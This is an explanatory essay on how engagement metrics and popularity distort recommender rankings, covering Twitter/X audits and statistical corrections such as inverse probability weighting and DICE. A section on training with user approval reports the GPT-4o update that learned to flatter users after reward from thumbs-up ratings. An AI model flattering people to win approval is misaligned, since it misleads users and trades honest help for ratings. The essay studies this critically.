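A session has two parts. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. In the second, system 2 would like to leave but system 1 keeps going, for p/(1 − p) further items on average, and each of these costs the user W. The expected length of a session, T, and its expected value, U, are therefore

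T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

U = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The user knows roughly how visits tend to go, and stays away if U would be negative.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform changes only p.

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Value of the session to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 (a visit would be worth −9, so the user stays away) |

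Engagement nearly triples between the first row and the fourth, while the session loses nine tenths of its value. Sessions are longest, at 15 items, when p is about 0.91 and the user gets no value from the visit. If the platform raises p any further, the user goes straight from the longest sessions to quitting.

The platform could also have reached 14 items per session if p were 0 and q rose to about 0.93 because the items held the user's deliberate interest for longer. Each session would then be worth 28 instead of 1. Both cases have the same session length, so a platform that records only that cannot distinguish them.

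A change to the content usually affects several of these quantities at once. Suppose that more moreish items are also a little more enjoyable, so that v is 3 + p. The value of a session then rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 when p is near 0.55, and falls after that. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.94, where the session is worth nothing. In this case, a platform that starts with dull content and increases engagement benefits its users at first, but it can't tell from its engagement figures when that stops.

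Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable content for only two reasons. Either the engaging content is more moreish, or it holds system 2's interest for longer but gives less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would be enough. They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly ideal if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

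In this model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, and users don't see each other's choices. The harm arises entirely because the platform treats users' behaviour as evidence of what they prefer.

The deliberate side may not always be right. Somebody who planned to read about the budget but spent half an hour laughing at dog videos may have had a better evening. But the model may be too optimistic about habits. It assumes people can predict the value of their visits, and it leaves out how an addictive product can change what its users enjoy later.

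### Engagement ranking on Twitter and X

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter that tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 American users and installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

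The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological list, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

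Overall, people liked Twitter's selection slightly better than the chronological one. The gain is small given how much prediction the ranking involves, but the chronological list is a demanding comparison because it comes entirely from accounts that people chose to follow. For political tweets, people preferred the chronological selection. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so the ranking that increased time spent was not the one people said they preferred for political tweets.

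What people say they want is only another proxy for V. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference. The result was less angry and less partisan, mainly because tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side had dropped out. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. Somebody who thinks people should hear from the other side will not regard this as a clear improvement.

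The study covers only the top ten tweets at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. A ranking can also affect whom people follow, which would gradually change the chronological list that Milli and colleagues used for comparison.

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues shows that this happens. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. The main analysis covers 4,965 people. For those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Their wellbeing did not change significantly, but it was measured with a general question about life satisfaction, which could easily miss a small benefit or harm from one website.

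The switch also made their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative and made them more likely to follow conservative activists. Afterwards, their chronological feeds contained 28 percent more posts by such activists than the feeds of people who had stayed with the chronological setting. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it, perhaps because they kept following the accounts they had found through it.

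Engagement went up, and so did the supply of the posts that the algorithm favoured, so the system changed the pool of posts as well as selecting from it. It is less clear whether V stayed the same, because the new followers of these accounts may have been glad to discover them, and the experiment did not ask people to rate individual posts.

More recent work suggests that the gap has not closed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that toxic content was 39 percent more common, and polarising content 32 percent more common, in X's algorithmic feed than in its other feed.

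*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds that young adults put together themselves with a feed designed to maximise engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. If stated preference and engagement were unrelated, both should have been about equally different from it. But people who arrange a feed for a researcher may choose what they think they ought to read, so good intentions could explain some of the difference.

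### Training on user approval

Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they train a model on its users' reactions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update's training had included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users soon complained that the model flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

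OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the mistake partly to the new signal from user ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings were probably one cause among several, since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

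OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the release, and they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and went ahead. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, in *The New York Times*. Four of them said users in the trial preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

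This second result is the more troubling one. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Daily return favoured the same flattering version, even though it looks like a natural remedy for this problem because it depends on what people think of a product after they have used it.

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests a reason. In their model, the user's deliberate side decides whether to visit, and it chooses to visit whenever a visit is worth anything at all. In the earlier example, the user comes back for sessions worth 1 as reliably as for sessions worth 10. A high return rate therefore shows that people expect to gain something, but not how much. It is even weaker evidence of value if people have become dependent on the product.

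OpenAI went on using this measure. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came to do, and that it tracked whether they returned because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Its next default model, GPT-5, flattered people less, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

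Users don't see how others have rated a chatbot's answers, so social influence cannot explain the flattery. Training is also a more powerful optimisation method than ranking, because it produces new responses instead of choosing among existing ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a simple example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring system may learn to reward length, and the model then writes longer answers that are no more informative. Flattery could arise in the same way, because good answers often please people, but a model can also learn to please them without answering well.

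Other evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond an accident at one company. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could lead users to give up control over their judgments or decisions in ways they would regret. Such conversations were a small minority, but users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people may want to be told what to do, as the study acknowledges. A rating made on the spot cannot show whether they regretted it later. The newsletter Platformer describes another study, in which people trusted chatbots more and rated them higher when the chatbots endorsed their behaviour.

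### The case for engagement

Defenders of engagement as a measure can point out that the data is abundant and easy to collect. Every visit produces some, whereas few users answer surveys, and nobody could ask each user about each of millions of videos. People also usually spend more time on things they value. Their behaviour may reflect their preferences more accurately than their survey answers do, since people can easily say they prefer documentaries even if they rarely watch them.

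More data reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose 20 percent of people click on a video because of its title and only 5 percent are glad they did. After a hundred million showings, the platform will have measured the click rate very precisely, but that rate will still be four times the share of people who were glad they clicked. A survey of 400 viewers would be much less precise, but it would measure satisfaction directly.

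Whether engagement and value go together depends on the platform and the content. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes Meta's attempt to check this for short videos by asking randomly chosen users how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Users agreed only 48 percent of the time when Meta's earlier rules for inferring interests had classed a video as a match.

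Meta then trained a model to predict the survey answers from its existing engagement predictions, and users now agreed 63 percent of the time. In a trial with more than 10 million people, adding the model's score to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4 percent, reduced low ones by 6.8 percent, and increased total engagement by 5.2 percent.

Both sides can use this result. The engagement data evidently contained a good deal of information about what interested people, and showing them more of what interested them also made them more active. But Meta found that information only by asking users directly. The gain in engagement also shows that the old ranking had not been maximising engagement over the whole trial. It had favoured videos with high immediate engagement, which turned out to be a poor guide even to later engagement.

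Meta was evaluating its own product, and the survey itself also has limits. A video can match someone's interests perfectly and still be one of forty they wish they had not watched that evening.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether changes that increase engagement also increase surveyed satisfaction, which is more useful than a single correlation. On Reels, engagement and satisfaction rose together. On Twitter, the engagement ranking did slightly better than a chronological list overall but worse for political tweets. With GPT-4o, ratings and return visits were higher for an update that OpenAI withdrew within days. A good result for one kind of content is therefore weak evidence about another, and it can go out of date because the ranking changes what people post and whom they follow.

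## Ways to estimate quality from influenced data

A platform whose counts reflect ranking and social influence can still try to estimate what people would have chosen without either. It can collect data less affected by them from some of its users, correct the data it already has, or ask people what they thought of an item. These methods all depend on people's responses, so they may show how much people like an item on average or after consideration, but not whether it has merit independent of what anyone likes.

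### A group that sees no counts

The simplest method copies Music Lab's independent condition. The platform randomly assigns a small fraction of visitors to pages that list items in random order and without popularity counts, and judges the items by those visitors' choices alone. This recovers the independent share, which approximates the average first impression of the platform's users. The method assumes that these visitors don't learn elsewhere what is popular, which is reasonable for unknown songs but not for a widely reviewed film.

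*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for the pictures that advertise Netflix's titles. For a small fraction of traffic, the system picks a title's picture at random from the available ones and records the probability of each pick. Ordinary records would make a new system that chooses different pictures look worse than it is, because the current system shows some pictures far more often than others.

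Visitors who see a random page get worse recommendations. In Gaeta and colleagues' model, random display lets the best item win but lowers the average quality of what people choose. If each visitor compares two items drawn at random from 100, the average choice is better than only about two thirds of the catalogue, and the best item gets 2 percent of choices. The total loss can still be small. If 1 percent of visitors see random pages and download half as much as usual, the platform loses 0.5 percent of its downloads.

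A large catalogue is a bigger problem. Netflix only has to compare the pictures for one title, but if 100,000 people each chose one song from a million, there would be on average one choice for every ten songs. The platform could limit the random pages to a shortlist, but it would probably use popularity to choose the shortlist.

Even a small independent group can help test other methods. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) points out that a random sample of ordinary clicks still reflects popularity, so it is a poor test of whether a method has removed popularity's influence. It instead uses data from people who saw items at random, or from people who saw all the items in the test.

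### Downloads per trial

A site that records trials as well as downloads can use the conversion rate, which is downloads divided by trials. It measures how much the people who try an item like it at first. The method works even on a page sorted by popularity, because a song in first place gets more trials as well as more downloads, and dividing one by the other removes the advantage. It fails if popularity also affects what people do after trying a song, or if the title attracts unusual listeners.

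Van Hentenryck and colleagues say that a site can recover conversion rates accurately and quickly. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of trials. For a song that 40 percent of listeners keep, the standard error is about 15 percentage points after 10 trials, 5 after 100 and 1 after 2,500. Songs at the bottom of a sorted list may never get enough trials for a precise estimate.

Collecting more trials does not remove the effect of a visible count. In the third Music Lab experiment, the conversion rate was higher in the influence worlds, where people saw counts. If the counts caused even part of that difference, a site that showed them could measure its conversion rates very precisely and still overestimate how much people would like the songs if the counts were hidden.

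### Weighting by the chance of being shown

Survey statisticians have long known how to correct for underrepresented groups. If young people are half as likely as others to answer a survey, each young person's answer gets twice the weight. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to recommender systems. It compares showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug, since in both cases researchers see the result only for the people who received it.

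Let pᵤᵢ be the probability that the site shows item i to user u, and let yᵤᵢ be 1 if the user downloads the item and 0 otherwise. With N users, the estimated share who would download the item if everyone saw it is

Qᵢ = (1/N) × Σ yᵤᵢ / pᵤᵢ,

where the sum covers the users who saw it. Dividing by the probability gives this method its name, inverse probability weighting.

Suppose a site has 2,000 visitors and chooses at random who sees each item.

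| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who see it | 1,000 | 100 |
| Probability of being shown | 50% | 5% |
| Downloads | 50 | 10 |
| Weight of each download | 2 | 20 |
| Estimated downloads if all 2,000 saw it | 100 | 200 |
| Standard error of the estimate | about 14 | about 60 |

A has five times as many downloads as B, but B would probably have twice as many as A if everybody saw both. The evidence is not strong, because B's estimate depends on ten people and its lead is only about 1.6 standard errors.

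In this example, weighting gives the same result as dividing downloads by showings. The results can differ when the site shows B to some groups more often than others. Suppose half the visitors are metal fans, the site showed B to 80 of the 1,000 fans and 20 of the 1,000 others, and all ten downloads came from fans. Each fan had an 8 percent chance of seeing B, so each download has a weight of 12.5, and the estimate falls from 200 to 125. Weighting can correct for an unusual audience if the site's operators know how the site selected that audience.

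The method requires every item to have some chance of being shown to every user. An item that nobody sees gets no downloads, whatever its quality, and weighting cannot correct for this. The site can only guess its quality from similar items. Items that are very rarely shown are almost as much of a problem, because if an item has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being shown, a single download counts as 10,000. Sites therefore often cap the weights, which makes the estimates steadier but introduces some bias.

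Weighting also does not remove the effect of a visible count. Suppose item A's page shows 5,000 earlier downloads, which raises the share of viewers who download it from 3 to 5 percent. All 1,000 viewers saw that number, so every download still has a weight of 2. The estimate remains 100, although only 60 people would have downloaded A without the count. To correct this, the site would have to hide the count from some viewers at random and estimate the download rate from them.

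Schnabel and colleagues first tested the weighting method on film ratings, filling in the missing ones so that they had a complete set to check against. They then hid 95 percent of the ratings, mostly low ones, to mimic people mainly rating films they liked. One set of predictions had a true average error of 0.102 stars and another 0.026. Without weighting, the errors estimated from the visible ratings were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse set look better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

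The researchers knew the probability that each rating was visible in this test, but they had to estimate it in two tests on real data. In the first, 15,400 people rated songs of their own choice, and some of them also rated ten random songs. Weighting reduced the average error in predicting ratings of random songs from 1.15 stars to 0.81. The second test used ratings of coats from an imitation online shop, and the error fell only from 0.92 to 0.86. The researchers used a few of the random ratings to estimate the probabilities for songs, but they estimated those for coats from characteristics of the customers and coats. This difference may be one reason the error fell less for coats. Another may be that the coat data came from only 290 people.

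If an item's true chance of being shown is 5 percent but the site uses 10 percent, the estimate is half what it should be. Islam (2026), in *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback*, still lists this sensitivity to wrong probabilities among the method's weaknesses, along with high variance and a frequent need for randomised data.

Some causes of exposure don't appear in a site's records. For example, a friend's recommendation may make someone both more likely to watch a film and more likely to enjoy it. *PUID* (2026) describes methods that assume a limit on how far such hidden causes can shift the probabilities. Someone has to choose this limit, and the methods give some protection if it is right.

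Platforms can also create this problem themselves. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows that common practices, such as dividing a system into separate modules, can lead a platform to ignore information it has recorded. If one module uses a customer's age to decide what to show, and another estimates quality without using age, the estimates may reflect an age group's taste rather than a difference between items.

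Netflix sets the probabilities itself, so it does not have to estimate them. Kong and colleagues consider this the main reason their weighted estimates agree with live trials. When they compared three new designs for choosing pictures, the one with the best estimates overall was also the only one that clearly improved results in a live trial, raising Netflix's main measure of how well members discover titles by 0.127 percent. However, the comparison covered only three designs, and the estimates predict behaviour such as whether members play a title, which does not show whether they were glad they did.

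### Separating interest from conformity

Another approach tries to remove the effect of popularity from each person's choices. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding*, call their version DICE. It gives every combination of a user and an item a score with two parts:

score = interest + conformity.

Interest is how well an item suits a user, and conformity is how strongly the item's popularity attracts that user. Both can vary between users. One customer may buy a bestselling bicycle for its tyres, and another because it is popular.

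Clicks alone do not show how much of an item's score comes from interest and how much from conformity. A score of 10 could be 7 for interest and 3 for conformity, or 2 and 8. Zheng and colleagues therefore look at which items people pass over. If someone picks a film with 200 viewers over one with 20,000, popularity can't explain the choice, so the person was probably more interested in the first film. If the person picks the film with 20,000 viewers, either interest or conformity could be the reason. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) explains the principle that when one cause cannot account for an outcome, the other becomes more likely.

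DICE learns about interest mainly from choices of less popular items. It learns about conformity from all choices, assuming that conformity always favours the more popular item. Training starts with pairs of items that differ greatly in popularity, where this assumption is safest, and gradually adds pairs that are closer in popularity. DICE also keeps its descriptions of interest and conformity as different as possible.

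The assumption is doubtful for people who avoid whatever is popular. A person may also have "passed over" a film only because they never saw it listed. DICE treats popularity as a measure of conformity, even though a film may be popular because many people independently like it. The most popular film can never be the less popular choice in a pair, so the pairs DICE uses to learn about interest include it only as a film that somebody passed over. Other parts of the training can make up for this, but the method may still undervalue films that deserve their popularity.

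Zheng and colleagues tested DICE on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix, counting only five-star ratings as choices. They built the test data so that popular films did not dominate, then checked how many of a user's withheld choices appeared among 20 recommendations. The table shows the results with the simpler of their two basic models.

| | MovieLens | Netflix |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.9% | 11.2% |
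| Best version of inverse weighting | 14.1% | 11.2% |
| DICE | 16.3% | 12.6% |

The comparison is a little unfair to weighting, because Zheng and colleagues used an item's popularity as a substitute for its chance of being shown. The test data also came from films that people had chosen to watch and rate under ordinary conditions. Even with fewer popular films in the data, we still don't know why people chose the films. The results therefore show that DICE predicts choices better when popular films are less dominant, but not that its interest score matches what people would choose alone.

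Newer methods have been tested more fairly. Islam's method starts with a trained recommender and estimates how far popularity explains each choice by comparing the item's general appeal with how well it suits the user's past interests. It then subtracts the popularity component from the recommender's descriptions of users and items. On three data sets with unbiased test data, it outperformed earlier corrections and improved recommendations of both popular and niche items.

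This is good evidence that such corrections help predict what people like when popularity does not determine what they see. They come closest to recovering how much each kind of user likes something on average. But the method still needs a rule for what counts as popularity's influence. Someone who has only listened to rock may love a famous jazz record the first time they hear it, and the method will tend to attribute their choice to the record's fame because jazz doesn't fit their past interests.

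### Votes over time

Outsiders usually cannot randomise what a website shows or see how many people viewed each item, but they may be able to track votes as they arrive. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, recorded votes and positions every ten minutes for about two weeks on five sections of Reddit and on Hacker News, a similar site about technology.

Stoddard defines an article's quality as the votes it would get if every article reached the same number of users and nobody saw scores or other social signals. On Reddit, this means upvotes minus downvotes. It is close to the independent share, and measures the average liking of the people who vote on each site. The model for the number of votes an article gets in ten minutes is a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts:

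expected votes = exp(quality + position effect + a × age + b × log(score)).

The exponential turns the sum into a product, so each factor multiplies the expected votes. If the same articles get four times as many votes at position 10 as at position 40, then 8 votes at position 10 count the same as 2 votes at position 40. The age term accounts for news losing its appeal as it gets older, and the score term for readers responding to earlier votes.

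Position clearly affected how many votes articles received on Hacker News. Stoddard compared articles that had entered the main ranking within half an hour of submission and with exactly three votes. Their starting position depended on which other articles were in the ranking at the time. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second page.

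In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) explain when click data can be used to separate the effect of an item's position from its appeal. If one article is always first and another always second, the first may get more clicks because it is better or because of its position, and no amount of click data can show which. Articles must sometimes change places, or similar articles must appear in different positions. These swaps must link all the positions, directly or through other positions, but not every pair of positions needs a swap. Articles on Reddit and Hacker News move up and down constantly, so this condition is probably met there.

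Stoddard then tested the model on Music Lab. The model used data only from the worlds where participants saw download counts and a sorted list, and predicted how many downloads each song would get in the independent condition, where people chose alone. The predictions were too low overall but otherwise matched the real numbers closely. This is impressive, but the model combined eight worlds in which different songs had been lucky, so much of the luck averaged out. Reddit has only one history, so luck can't be averaged out this way there.

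The next table gives the rank correlations between estimated quality and two other quantities, an article's final score and its estimated number of views.

| | Quality and score | Quality and views |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Reddit, r/todayilearned | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Reddit, r/videos | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Reddit, r/pics | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Reddit, r/news | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Music Lab | 0.57 | 0.35 |
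| Reddit, r/worldnews | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Stoddard concludes that popularity reflects quality more strongly on Hacker News and Reddit than the Music Lab experiments would suggest. The relationship is stronger on Hacker News and r/todayilearned, but about the same as in Music Lab on r/news and slightly weaker on r/worldnews. Few mediocre articles became very popular, and few good articles in the data ended with low scores.

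Social influence still affects the estimates. Stoddard dropped the score term for r/news and r/pics because the full model implied, absurdly, that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50. If readers in those two sections voted for articles because others had, the quality estimates include some of that influence, which would make quality and popularity appear to agree more than they do.

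Where the score term remained, the model assumed that earlier votes affect every article in the same way. The model also left out comments and anything readers had heard elsewhere. Hager and colleagues found in simulations that such omissions matter more when the model's errors are related to items' positions in the ranking. Votes determine the ranking on these sites, so an article that gained votes from a lively discussion would also rise, and the model's estimate of quality could include the effect of the discussion.

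An article's score and its estimated quality also depend on the same votes, so ten extra votes by chance would raise both. The median article in the data had only 38 votes on Reddit and 21 on Hacker News, so such chance differences could noticeably raise the correlation.

The data also exclude articles that quickly disappeared. Of about 5,000 submissions to Hacker News, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. Some of the others may have been good, but they got too few votes to estimate their quality. The correlations therefore apply only to articles that had already attracted some attention. On Reddit, users often submit the same link more than once. Stoddard found that among videos that had over a million views on YouTube and eventually became popular on r/videos, 41 percent had failed there at least once before.

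### Asking people afterwards

All these methods infer what people like from what they do. To measure what users like on reflection, a platform can ask them whether an item was worth their time. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes the usual compromise, a system that learns to rank videos from both users' survey answers and their recorded behaviour.

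In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three survey questions on a large social media platform. Between December 2024 and January 2025, separate groups of users in 18 countries each answered one of the questions directly after a recommended video. The survey included videos that users had skipped, so it was not limited to those they had enjoyed. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for some kinds of people being less likely to respond.

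They tested how well each answer helped to predict whether a person would come back the next day.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| With "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| With "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |
| With "How likely or unlikely are you to return…to view more posts like this?" | 83.0% |

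Bakhshi and colleagues prefer the last question because it predicts whether people return. But OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that returning is only weak evidence of value. The table shows that "worth your time" measures something that next-day return does not, which could be a reason to use that question when studying what people like on reflection.

Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict how users would answer the question about returning. In a 14-day trial, the platform ranked videos higher if the model predicted a positive answer and lower if it predicted a negative one. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 percent and reported content fell by 1.4 percent. These improvements are small but useful, and the researchers acknowledge that the results do not establish a long-term benefit to users. They did not test a ranking based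 on "worth your time".

Meta says that ranking Facebook Reels by predicted interest reduced generic recommendations based on popularity and showed people more niche videos. Survey answers can therefore counteract some of popularity's effect on a ranking. But people may know that a video has a million likes, and this may influence their answers. Both surveys also appeared while people were still using the app. Asking again after a day or a week would better measure whether people like a video on reflection, although many would have forgotten it by then.

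A platform could reduce the influence of counts by asking the independent group its questions. Suppose it has ten million users, places 1 percent of them in that group, and gets a later answer from 1 percent of the group. That gives 1,000 answers, or one for every ten videos in a catalogue of 10,000. The platform would still need a model to predict the missing answers, and if that model were trained on ordinary clicks and views, its predictions could reflect some of the influence of counts and rankings.
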